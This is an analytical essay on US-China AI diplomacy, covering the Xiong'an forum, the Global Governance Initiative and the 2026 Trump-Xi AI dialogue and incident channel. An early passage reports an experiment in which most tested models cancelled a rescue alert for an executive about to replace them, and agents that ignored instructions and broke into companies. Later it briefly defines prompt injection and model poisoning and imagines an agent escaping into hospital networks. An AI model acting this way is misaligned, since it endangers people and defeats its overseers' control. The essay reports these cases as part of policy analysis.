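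The American armed forces can fix their own use of chatbots without China's help, but they are less able to manage alone an encounter at sea in which both navies rely on AI. There is some evidence that talks help with this kind of shared risk. About five years ago, according to Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*, serious defence officials in each capital were close to convinced that the other was putting AI on or near the nuclear button. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, affirmed that humans should keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the two governments have managed to discuss their own conduct as well as other people's crimes.

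Loss of control over AI is a more awkward omission, because Friedman worries about it himself. His 2025 column describes superintelligent machines as a new species and recounts an experiment with Anthropic in which an executive who was about to replace an AI model lay unconscious in a dangerously hot server room. More than half of the models tested cancelled the rescue alert. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, points to a series of recent cases in which AI agents ignored instructions and broke into companies. These cases did not necessarily involve anyone with bad intentions.

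Thornton and Friedman may have chosen the risk that their hosts would find easiest to accept. Thorbecke (2026) observed in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that a September essay on the dangers of AI by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, put human misuse first and did not mention extinction. Many defences against malicious use also work against rogue AI agents, since repairing a flaw keeps out both agents and thieves. But arrests and threats of punishment work only against people. If the intruder in the blackout example had been an agent acting against its developer's wishes, the US and Chinese governments could both have spent weeks looking for a nonexistent gang.

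Governments have also been accused of malicious use. According to Just Security, an American online journal, Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to coordinate a hacking campaign. CFR cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike in which intrusions linked to China rose by 38% in 2025. CFR thinks such a pace would be impractical without AI, though the count alone cannot show that. These are American accusations, but Mundie says openly that both countries do such things.

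Mundie would reply that deterrence restrains governments, and it probably does keep them from destroying each other's power grids. But it has not stopped them from spying or from planting malware for later use, and that malware is a large part of why the investigators in the example suspect China. The two governments' own behaviour has made a misunderstanding more likely. A promise to stay out of each other's grids, if both kept it, would probably do more to prevent mistaken retaliation than any amount of joint police work. It would also be far harder to get, because each government would give up a weapon and could not easily check that the other had done the same.

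This suggests a less flattering reason for choosing malicious use, which is that criminals are an easy subject because both governments can condemn them without admitting to anything. Singer's argument against waiting for a grand bargain is a decent defence of starting with malicious use, since the two countries cannot yet agree on which AI risks are most serious.

Even so, Chen and Friedman may not mean the same thing by "malicious". Chen was most concerned about deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" that could upset social order, and ranked cyber threats second. Friedman is most concerned about an attack on infrastructure. If American officials agreed to fight malicious use in general, China could ask them to help suppress political speech. A short list of forbidden targets, such as power grids, banks and hospitals, would avoid most of that disagreement.

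## What is the Global Governance Initiative, and what did the Xiong'an forum do about AI?

Thornton and Friedman were in Xiong'an for a conference on international institutions, where AI was one of many subjects. The Chinese government held it to promote the Global Governance Initiative (GGI), a set of principles for reforming those institutions. Xi Jinping proposed the GGI on 1 September 2025 in Tianjin, at a meeting of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping that includes China, Russia and India.

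The GGI has five principles, which Bidya Devi Bhandari, a former president of Nepal, listed at the forum, according to Xinhua's *China hosts global governance forum to pool wisdom for better future* (2026). In plain words they are:

- Sovereign equality. Every state has the same right to take part in decisions and to choose its own political system, whatever its size or wealth.
- International rule of law. The same rules apply to everyone, and powerful states cannot pick the ones they like.
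- Multilateralism. States settle common problems together, above all in the United Nations.
- A people-centred approach. International cooperation should make ordinary people's lives better.
- Practical outcomes. Governments should get things done, and not only issue statements.

Hardly any government would publicly object to these principles, and much of the list is already in the UN Charter, but the principles can conflict. If a government jails its critics, sovereign equality suggests that other states should not interfere, while a people-centred approach might suggest that they should protest. China's concept paper on the GGI treats sovereign equality as the first premise of global governance, so it is fairly clear that Beijing would put sovereign equality first.

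Xi had launched three similar initiatives before this one. The Global Development Initiative (2021) is about growth and poverty. Under the Global Security Initiative (2022), no state should make itself safer at another's expense, and under the Global Civilization Initiative (2023), no state should impose its values on others. The GGI is about the institutions where governments would turn such ideas into rules.

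Wang said in October 2025 that China wanted to "reform and improve, rather than replace" the present system, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Attends the Lanting Forum and Delivers Remarks* (2025). This is believable, if only because China has a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council and could easily lose both in a new system. In the same speech, he supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI.

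### What "support" means

By October 2025 Wang counted more than 140 countries and international organisations as supporters of the GGI. In *China proposes reforms on AI, UN and global governance at UN meeting*, a *China Daily* article, Minlu Zhang (2026) gave a figure of nearly 160 by May 2026, but described these as "positive responses", which is a weaker term than support. Both totals combine countries with organisations, so they don't show what share of the UN's 193 members support the GGI.

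Support in this sense doesn't commit a state to anything specific, because the GGI is not a treaty and has no members, fees or obligations. A government can endorse it in one sentence of a joint statement with China and then vote as it likes at the UN.

Joining a Group of Friends takes slightly more effort than responding positively. These are informal groups of diplomats who meet to promote a shared cause at the UN, and China has set up groups for the GGI in New York, Geneva and Vienna. More than 60 countries had joined by May, well under half the number that Wang said had responded positively. On 28 May, Wang and the foreign ministers of Pakistan, Turkmenistan, Kyrgyzstan, Cuba and Zimbabwe attended a meeting in New York. The group issued a joint communiqué supporting the UN's authority and international law. These numbers are decent evidence that many governments want to be on good terms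 with China and like the general idea, but poor evidence that 160 governments and organisations would back a Chinese proposal on AI.

On 17 June the Chinese government published a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. A reporter at the paper's launch asked Wang what China would do to make the GGI more concrete (Zhao, 2026, *China to host first Xiong'an Global Governance Forum this autumn*). Wang named four areas of work for the year. One was the forum itself, and another was governance in new fields, including how to make sure that technology serves people.

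### The forum

The forum ran from 23 to 25 October. Its official theme was restoring confidence between countries and reforming global governance. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, founded in 1949 to deal with foreign politicians and scholars outside formal diplomatic channels, hosted the forum. The institute works closely with the foreign ministry.

Nearly 400 people attended the opening, from more than 90 countries and from organisations including the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. They came from business, universities, the media and youth groups as well as politics, and several of the politicians Xinhua quotes had left office. Official accounts call them "representatives", but most, like Thornton and Friedman, could take a message home but could not commit their governments to anything.

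Wang opened the forum by reading a letter from Xi. Xi wrote that shortfalls in peace, development, security and governance were growing, and he invited other countries to help put the GGI into practice. The published summaries of the letter do not mention AI.

In May, Wang had explained the choice of Xiong'an by calling it a "city of the future" where countries could work together on reform. It is also one of Xi's projects. The government announced plans for the new city in 2017, mainly as a place to move some of Beijing's offices, universities and companies. Foreign visitors rarely see it. During the forum, officials showed guests its cloud-computing facilities and a smart-city centre with a robot dog. Holding the forum there let China present itself as a country that already uses AI to run public services.

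Most of Wang's keynote speech was about older institutions. He wanted the Security Council to act faster and give developing countries more weight. He also wanted reform of international finance and a trading system built around the World Trade Organization. He raised AI near the end, alongside the deep sea, the polar regions and outer space. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat says Global Governance Initiative increasingly relevant* (2026) reports that Wang called for "evolving an AI governance structure based on general consensus soon".

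"General consensus" could mean two things. In UN practice, a text passes by consensus when no state asks for a vote, so any government can hold it up and the wording tends to become vague. In ordinary speech, the phrase means only that most countries agree, so a structure could go ahead even if a few objected. Wang also gave no date for "soon".

Whichever he meant, the keynote leaves the decision to the world's governments as a whole. Wang's emphasis was different when he told Thornton and Friedman the same day that China and the United States should discuss global rules together.

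### Eight actions, one of them on AI

Wang ended by announcing eight "practical actions". Xinhua's full Chinese text gives them as follows:

1. Host a successful APEC summit in November and promote an Asia-Pacific free-trade area.
2. Go on supporting UN reform, including a leaner and more efficient organisation.
3. Hold more activities through the Group of Friends and invite more countries to join.
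4. Promote the UN agreement on marine life in the high seas, and support the city of Xiamen's bid to host its secretariat.
5. "Correct" the global governance of human rights by giving the right to development a prominent place, and train people from developing countries in economic, social and cultural rights.
6. Publish a Chinese position paper on outer space.
7. Publish a progress report on China's AI capacity-building plan for developing countries.
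8. Set up a research centre on global governance, which will publish an annual report and a "global governance index".

Several of these were already under way, and three are mostly publications. The index could matter more than it sounds, because whoever compiles it has to decide what counts as good global governance.

The English account overstates the seventh action. Xinhua's *China announces actions to further improve global governance* (2026) says China will "deepen international cooperation in artificial intelligence", but doesn't mention a report. In the Chinese text, the action is to publish a report reviewing the past two years, with the purpose of deepening cooperation. None of the listed actions addresses the rules that Wang wanted to discuss with the United States.

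### The capacity-building plan

AI capacity-building means helping countries get the computers, data, skilled people and institutions they need to use AI and eventually develop their own. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the subject by consensus, with American support. That September, Wang announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the plan has ten actions under five headings, which include digital infrastructure, training and safety.

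The progress report was out by 26 October, when Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, described it to reporters. It collects results, lessons and examples from the plan's first two years. Guo gave no figures in his summary, which China News Service published in full, but he did give the report's main idea, that access to technology is the starting point and independent development is the goal. For example, a health ministry that pays a foreign company for a chatbot to answer nurses' questions has access, but it loses the service if the company withdraws or the company's government forbids the sale. A ministry whose own staff can adapt an open-weight model to the local language, run it on local machines and catch its mistakes is much less vulnerable.

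In July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, Xinhua reported in September. Spread evenly over roughly 130 developing countries, the 1,000 places a year come to seven or eight people per country. That could make a difference to a small ministry, but very little to a country the size of Nigeria. The first course under the promise ran for six days at Peking University in September, with participants from 37 countries, according to Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026).

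Counting training places does not show whether the training works. A UN scientific panel on AI addressed this problem in a November 2026 brief, which the UN Innovation Network summarises in *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The panel found that figures for computing power, models and training are an incomplete measure of AI capacity. Models perform much worse in many under-represented languages, so a country can have access and still get little from it. The panel also supports a good part of China's approach. It found that building frontier models is only one route to AI capacity. AI tools made for specific tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits.

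The panel also found that users can get round a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Wider access to Chinese or American models may therefore lead to wider misuse, unless somebody tests them in those languages first.

The plan partly conflicts with what Thornton and Friedman asked for. The progress report recommends open source and openness, and Chinese companies already publish strong, freely downloadable models. Friedman and his adviser Craig Mundie want China and the United States to control the distribution of models that are good at hacking. China cannot release a model openly and also control who gets it. It could publish modest models freely and hold back the few dangerous ones, and developing countries need not lose much if the panel is right that countries can benefit without frontier models. But Chinese officials would then have to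 tell some of those countries that they could not have certain models, after two years of criticising others for monopolising AI.

The criticism has been quite sharp. At the opening of the September course, the business outlet Yicai reported, Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, warned against letting "individual countries" and a few companies monopolise AI resources and against the "law of the jungle". Liu named nobody, but he very likely meant to include the United States. Seven weeks later Wang told two Americans that their country and China should develop AI together.

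### What participants told Chinese reporters

*Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (Hu, 2026), published in the state newspaper *Global Times*, is the fullest account of the forum's AI sessions. It describes the sessions as well attended and lively, and says people asked about public services, security threats and the gap between rich and poor countries. It mentions no joint statement or agreed rule on AI. Its quotations come largely from interviews, so they are better evidence of what a few participants thought, or of what the newspaper chose to print, than of what happened at the sessions.

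Pan Jingyu, who directs a centre for AI cooperation between China and other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, praised cheap and open Chinese models for giving poorer countries a chance to catch up. Pan also warned that attackers are turning language models into weapons, which makes attacks easier to launch. This is close to what Friedman has been writing, but Pan added a second group of threats in which the AI system is itself the weak point. In prompt injection, an attacker gets an AI system to follow instructions hidden in a web page or document it reads. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model or its training data. Pan also listed AI agents that take actions nobody authorised. Thornton and Friedman did not raise this last danger with Wang, at least according to the Chinese readout, so it is useful that a Chinese state newspaper reported it from the same conference.

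Andrea Renda is director of research at the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels. He called China a pioneer and thought that Europe, with its expensive energy and old industries, could learn from how China applies AI in factories and public services. But he said any model based on Xiong'an should keep data under local control and let communities share in the value that comes from it. He also said that European cities cannot be rebuilt from scratch.

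Lyu Deqiang, who heads the Singapore chapter of the Global Responsible AI Council, said that large powers, including China, the United States and the EU, mostly shape AI governance, and valued the forum because it let smaller countries speak. This compliment to the hosts is also a decent argument against letting Beijing and Washington write the first draft of global rules.

*Global Times* had little reason to quote hostile guests, and its article quotes none. Renda's condition and Lyu's complaint are probably more reliable than the praise around them, because the newspaper had less to gain from printing them.

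### Sovereignty, rights and influence

Critics make two main complaints about China's plans for global governance. Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, argued in *China's Global Threat to Human Rights* (2020) that Beijing was using its economic power and its position at the UN to weaken international human rights protections. Nadège Rolland, of the US-based National Bureau of Asian Research, concluded in *China's Vision for a New World Order* (2020) that Chinese leaders wanted a loose and partial dominance, largely over the developing world. Both wrote five years before the GGI, so they were criticizing the thinking behind it.

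Wang's fifth action gives Roth's complaint some fresh support. China ratified the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights in 2001, but it has never ratified the one on civil and political rights, which covers free speech and fair trials. A plan to "correct" human rights governance by promoting development, with training only in the first kind of rights, fits that record closely. (The United States has the opposite record, having ratified only the covenant on civil and political rights.)

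For AI, the problem is "digital sovereignty", which Guo said China wants others to respect, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). A country that controls its own data and systems is better protected against foreign companies and governments. But the same control lets the government order every chatbot in the country to refuse questions about an opposition leader, and under a strict reading of sovereign equality no other state should object. Renda's condition was different, since he wanted communities to have some control and some of the benefit.

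The complaint about influence is accurate, but on its own it is a weak reason to reject a proposal. China convened the forum and wants the high-seas secretariat in Xiamen, and its new research centre will compile the index. Countries that host institutions tend to gain influence over them, and the United States has benefited for 80 years from having the UN in New York and the International Monetary Fund in Washington. A better reason is China's refusal to accept a 2016 ruling by an international tribunal against most of its claims in the South China Sea. That refusal is hard to reconcile with the principle that powerful states should not choose which rules they follow.

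China's supporters reply that developing countries have too little say in existing institutions. Guy Ryder, a UN under-secretary-general, told the forum that the system is "still designed without giving developing countries sufficient weight". The evidence supports him. Africa has 54 UN members but no permanent seat on the Security Council. The United States holds about 16.5% of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 85%. A government in Zambia or Bangladesh can think this unfair without admiring China's political system.

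Ryder's point answers the complaint about influence better than the one about rights. If more governments had a vote on AI rules, the rules would probably do more to address cost, language and access, which rich countries easily overlook. But the person with the censored chatbot would be no better off, because the government that censored it would cast their country's vote.

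## What AI dialogue did Trump and Xi agree in September 2026?

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up the incident channel. The agreement takes up three sentences in each government's published results. Officials from the two countries had met about AI before, but those meetings achieved little.

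### From Geneva to Beijing

Fudan University traces the official talks to November 2023, when Xi and Joe Biden met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should discuss AI. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

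The American delegation wanted to discuss AI's risks and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry and said that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance. Chinese officials said in August 2024 that a second round of talks would follow at a suitable time, but none had taken place when Biden left office. The most solid result of those years, the November 2024 statement on keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, came out of a meeting between the two presidents.

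Trump's government did not resume the talks in 2025. Interest revived before the Beijing summit of May 2026. According to Fudan University, some on the American side hoped to use the summit to launch a dialogue and a formal means of communication to avoid accidental conflict. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two governments were still discussing arrangements for the visit.

On 19 May, after the summit, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had agreed to government talks about AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced the agreement by then. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found only informal confirmation, from Trump and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

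Specialists disagreed about how valuable this was. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of short assessments from Stanford University, called the promise of the new channels uncertain. Fudan University (2026) was more positive and thought the summit had helped give AI a more pragmatic place in the two governments' talks.

In July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, shortly before Xi's visit. They would cover the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models and the tensions caused by competition over them, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) also expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda. It reported a popular view among Chinese commentators that Washington had asked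 for talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China signed up 28 countries as AI partners at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. The dates don't support the conference as a motive, because the presidents had agreed to talk two months before it.

### Eight hours in New York

The talks took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York and lasted about eight hours, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television's *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场”* (2026). He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles economic relations with the United States, led the Chinese team. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, led the American team.

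AI was one item at a trade meeting. China Central Television listed the others: carrying out earlier trade agreements, matching tariff cuts by both countries, new boards for trade and investment, and an extension of the arrangements the two teams had made in Kuala Lumpur. The Xinhua report in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one short sentence at the end. Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, told reporters little more than that the two sides had opened a dialogue on AI, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026).

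China's commerce ministry gave more detail four days later. Its spokesman, He Yadong, said that He Lifeng and Bessent, the lead officials for each country, had held their "first dialogue" on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", *National Business Daily* reported in Chinese. This was the first dialogue in a new series, but the two countries had already met to discuss AI in Geneva more than two years earlier.

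The New York session also explains why, in the September agreement, both governments announced a "next" exchange in a dialogue that they had apparently only just created. Chinese state radio explicitly placed the first AI dialogue just before Xi's visit and the next one in November.

The United States seems to have wanted the incident channel more than China did. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Bessent focused on creating the channel. Lü Ningsi, a commentator for Phoenix Television, attributed the proposal to American worries about AI safety and a wish to avoid a complete technological split.

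Lü also said the Americans had made clear that export controls on advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment were not on the agenda. If so, they had excluded the subject Chinese officials had complained about in Geneva, which may partly explain why the Chinese were so quiet afterwards. Lü's own explanation was that American officials like to advertise concrete results to voters, while Chinese officials prefer to stress principles and avoid committing to details too early.

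### Two texts from one draft

The White House published its list of results at 23:29 Washington time on Friday 25 September, under the title *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *Science and Technology Daily* was carrying Xinhua's Chinese text of China's list by 16:08 Beijing time on Saturday, a little over four and a half hours later. The Korea Times quoted the American passage on AI in full, so the two texts can be compared.

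| | White House | Xinhua, English | Xinhua, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" | AI dialogue (人工智能对话) |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it | They agree to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | In November this year |
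| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | For AI incidents |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Nothing | Nothing |

The two English texts are nearly identical, even in phrases such as "risks and benefits related to", so officials had almost certainly agreed on a common draft. This makes the shared wording much firmer evidence of what the two sides agreed than a one-sided readout. It also suggests that somebody chose the remaining differences on purpose, or at least noticed them.

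The American "by November" differs only slightly from the Chinese "in November". A meeting on any day in November would fit the Chinese wording and the ordinary sense of the American one, but "by November" also allows October. The South Korean news agency Yonhap, in a report carried by The Korea Times, took the American line to refer to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. The Chinese text makes that reading less likely because it uses the same word for the "next" exchange as for the new dialogue. Xinhua's urgent news flash, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), called it the "next round", which also sounds like a meeting of officials rather than presidents.

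The AI passages in both lists omit human control and preventing misuse, two of Beijing's favourite ideas, although Wang's briefing at the end of the visit had included them. Perhaps the Chinese never asked for them, or the Americans refused. Either way, the words Wang repeated to Thornton and Friedman in October were Xi's position, not part of the written agreement.

News reports made the agreement sound more specific than it was. Several headlines, including CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), used the word "safety", which neither government used in the passage on AI. AI is seventh of the eight results Xinhua listed.

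### Did Xi agree to say "super intelligence"?

The Korea Times reported that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. He used "super intelligence" at the United Nations in September and wants the term in all American government documents. On the Friday of the visit, he said Xi had agreed to the change, according to webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026), and the White House fact sheet described it as a decision by both leaders.

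The Chinese text does not support the claim. Its AI item uses the ordinary term, *rengong zhineng* (artificial intelligence), three times, and "super intelligence" appears nowhere. Chinese officials seem to have published their list hours after the Americans announced the new term, and they kept the old one in otherwise almost identical wording. This substitution is stronger evidence than an omission would be, since the Chinese list also leaves out the American coal that the White House said China would buy, and that deal may still be real.

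The foreign ministry's reply that day was friendly and careful, and the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* reprinted it in full. The spokesperson said China "attaches importance to the U.S. position and respects the U.S. formulation", as translated in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The spokesperson added that the technology was still developing, so everyone could discuss the matter further and "seek consensus".

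The spokesperson called the term the American formulation and proposed looking for a consensus, which implies that the two countries did not yet have one. If Xi had agreed to the term, the spokesperson could have confirmed it. The ministry didn't contradict Trump, but doing so would have embarrassed him the day after a state visit. Most likely, Xi was polite about the new name, or told Trump that Americans could call the technology whatever they liked, and Trump took this as agreement. This is a guess, because neither government has published a transcript.

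The dispute matters because researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than humans at nearly everything. In that sense, a channel for "SI incidents" would be useless for now, because it would not cover a gang using an ordinary frontier model to attack a bank. The Trump administration plainly does not intend this, since it uses SI for all AI. But the two senses are already being confused. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel in November as covering each country's "superintelligence models". Any longer text based on the September agreement will need to define the term or drop it.

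### What the presidents said about risk and rules

Trump and Xi spoke differently about AI during the visit. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*. Trump has also said that beating China is the main thing in the AI race, Berkowitz noted.

Trump dismisses talk of human extinction from AI, but that is compatible with his treasury secretary going to New York to ask for an AI alert system. The American proposal was about threats to national security, which is a much narrower worry. Someone can dismiss the risk of extinction and still want Beijing to alert Washington if a Chinese model starts breaking into American power stations.

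Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the summit that the United States was committed to dialogue on super intelligence, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Stan, who quotes both remarks, adds that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI.

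Kratsios had in effect answered Wang's October proposal before Wang made it. Wang asked only for a discussion, which a dialogue could accommodate, but a discussion that gradually turns into rules is what Kratsios meant by drift. An American official who wanted to take up Wang's suggestion would have had to explain to the White House why it was not drift.

Some Chinese commentary went further than Xi. Diao Daming, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, told Chinese state radio that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI's "pace and direction". Xi's standard wording does not include pace. The addition is notable because several leaders of American AI companies were then calling for a slowdown, but a scholar's radio remark is not a Chinese offer to slow down.

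### What the agreement leaves open

In September, the two countries decided to have a channel for AI incidents, but their agreement contains no instructions for using it. If a Chinese company discovered that an AI agent it was testing had got onto the internet and into the computers of several American hospitals, but had not yet damaged anything, officials in Beijing could not learn from the agreement what to do with the channel.

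The two governments would have to decide whether a break-in at a few hospitals counted as an incident. Neither defined the word, as Stan and Berkowitz both pointed out. The American proposal from New York would cover only events that threaten national security, which this might or might not do. A very wide definition would overwhelm both governments with reports of misbehaving chatbots. But under a narrow one, Beijing might say nothing until patients were in danger, and by then the hospitals would already know about the break-in.

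The officials would also need to know whom to call, and the published texts don't name anyone. The trade negotiators might run the dialogue, since Bessent and He led the New York session and the commerce ministry said that follow-up work would continue under the trade consultations. But China's list puts AI and trade in separate items, which could mean that the dialogue will become a body with its own leaders. The texts also don't include a deadline for reporting, so either a call within the hour or a letter at the end of the month would comply with the agreement.

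All of this assumes that the company told the government. Developers will often be the first to notice that something has gone wrong with a model, and some will be reluctant to admit it. The agreement does not mention companies, so the channel will work badly unless each country has its own way of making developers report quickly.

The largest gap in the agreement is that Trump and Xi did not require either country to use the channel they agreed to establish. Berkowitz noted that some reporters compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but Washington and Moscow went further. Under a 1971 agreement, each had to notify the other immediately of an accident that could set off a nuclear weapon. A Chinese or American official who kept quiet about the hospitals would not be breaking any promise made in September 2026.

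It is also unclear which channel would handle a military accident involving AI. The two armed forces agreed during the visit to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua. If an AI system on a Chinese warship misidentified an American aircraft, officers would presumably use the military line, but the incident channel, on a plain reading, would also cover the event.

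Some of these gaps are normal, because presidents rarely settle details such as reporting deadlines, and officials usually fill them in later. According to EconoTimes, the governments were still developing the channel in mid-November, so Kevin Rudd's impression in October that it was already running was probably too optimistic.

### How people rated it

The summit produced no major breakthroughs and the one-page Chinese statement was light on details, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more positive in the same report. He saw the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management as an effort to make the relationship depend more on institutions and less on the friendship between the two presidents.

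The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) cites analysts who thought the new AI channel would matter more in the long term than the trade results. This is plausible, but the trade results were modest, and included a two-month extension of a truce and a promise to buy coal. Diao went further on Chinese state radio, describing the two countries as a "twin-engine" lead for global AI governance, which is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's rejection of global AI governance.

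Before the presidents met, Lü, at Phoenix Television, gave what is probably the best assessment. He thought the negotiators had mostly settled procedure and a framework, and that the test would be whether officials could carry them out. The three sentences the presidents approved a few days later did not change that assessment.

### Finance and trade officials in charge

Diplomats and security officials handled the 2024 Geneva meeting on AI, but in 2026 the two governments assigned their AI talks to the officials who negotiate tariffs, which has some advantages.

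The trade teams have kept meeting. New York was their eighth round of consultations, while the Geneva talks stopped after one. He Lifeng and Bessent can also get decisions from their presidents quickly. The Americans proposed an alert system on a Sunday, and it was in a White House fact sheet by the following Friday night. Bessent's department knows a good deal about protecting banks, which are among the most likely targets of an AI-assisted attack. He Lifeng used to run China's main planning agency, so he is familiar with technology policy.

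Neither Bessent's staff nor He's tests AI models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does that work. In China, several bodies share responsibility for AI, including the internet regulator and the ministries for science and industry. Bessent and He can invite people from these bodies, and will need to if the dialogue is to get beyond general statements. The New York talks also covered tariffs, rare earths and two new boards, so the discussion of AI cannot have gone very deep.

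A more serious worry is that negotiators could use AI safety as leverage in trade disputes. The New York talks also covered rare earths, which American manufacturers need and China largely controls. A negotiator who is losing an argument about them may be tempted to hold back on the incident channel. If either government cancelled a round of trade talks over tariffs, it would cancel the AI talks too. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, according to Phoenix Television, and the two-month extension took it only into January 2027.

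Moving AI back to the diplomats would not remove this danger, since any channel between the two governments is at risk when relations worsen. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks and military talks, neither of which concerned trade, because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. A channel that both presidents value for economic reasons may be safer than most.

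The arrangement is more awkward for Wang's idea of developing AI together. Trade officials would be the natural people to negotiate over chips, since they already negotiate over other trade issues, but the Americans have kept export controls off the agenda. The officials can therefore discuss AI's risks but not the commercial question that matters most to Chinese AI companies.

Wang's ministry led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, but He Lifeng leads the new series of talks. This might help explain why Wang didn't mention the AI dialogue in Xiong'an, although his spokesmen had discussed it quite freely in September. Any official American follow-up to Wang's remarks would have to go mainly through Bessent and He. Their agreement covers an exchange of views and a channel for incidents, but does not mention rules.

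## What would keeping AI under human control mean?

When Wang told Thornton and Friedman that AI must always stay under human control, he could have meant any of three things:

- People decide on the use of force. A commander, and not a machine, chooses what to attack.
- AI systems stay within the limits their operators set. They don't escape, resist correction or keep running after someone tells them to stop.
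- Governments steer the technology. They influence how fast it develops, which models companies release and who gets them.

One form of human control over AI does not guarantee another. An army can require an officer to approve every strike and still lose track of an AI agent in one of its laboratories, and a company that fully controls its agents can still publish a model that nobody can recall.

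Chinese officials rarely specify which they mean, though the context sometimes helps. In China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the phrase appears in a passage about testing that also asks developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, which suggests that it refers to how AI systems behave. Xi's remark to Trump on 19 November 2026, which Xinhua reported as a call to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, suggests the same meaning. American officials write more often about "judgment" and "accountability", usually when discussing weapons.

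### The decision to use nuclear weapons

The clearest joint text is about nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) both contain those words. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

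The statement covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind it. Suppose warning software shows 40 missiles on their way, and a president has about ten minutes to respond and no independent way to check the alarm in that time. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision and both governments have kept their word, even if the software misclassified a solar flare as an attack.

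American lawmakers have set a similar limit. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft does not include the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

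Neither government will let the other inspect its nuclear command software, so evidence of compliance would have to be indirect. A published American law would give Beijing some evidence, because officials who broke it would have to hide the violation from Congress as well as from China. A published Chinese doctrine would be weaker evidence, since the party could change it secretly. Officers from both countries could also work through a hypothetical false alarm together and explain who would check it, and how. This would show whether they had thought about the problem, though it would not prove anything about the software.

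### Weapons that choose their own targets

In Lima, the presidents also said that both countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" way. They agreed to little more than this on non-nuclear weapons, and violations would be difficult to detect.

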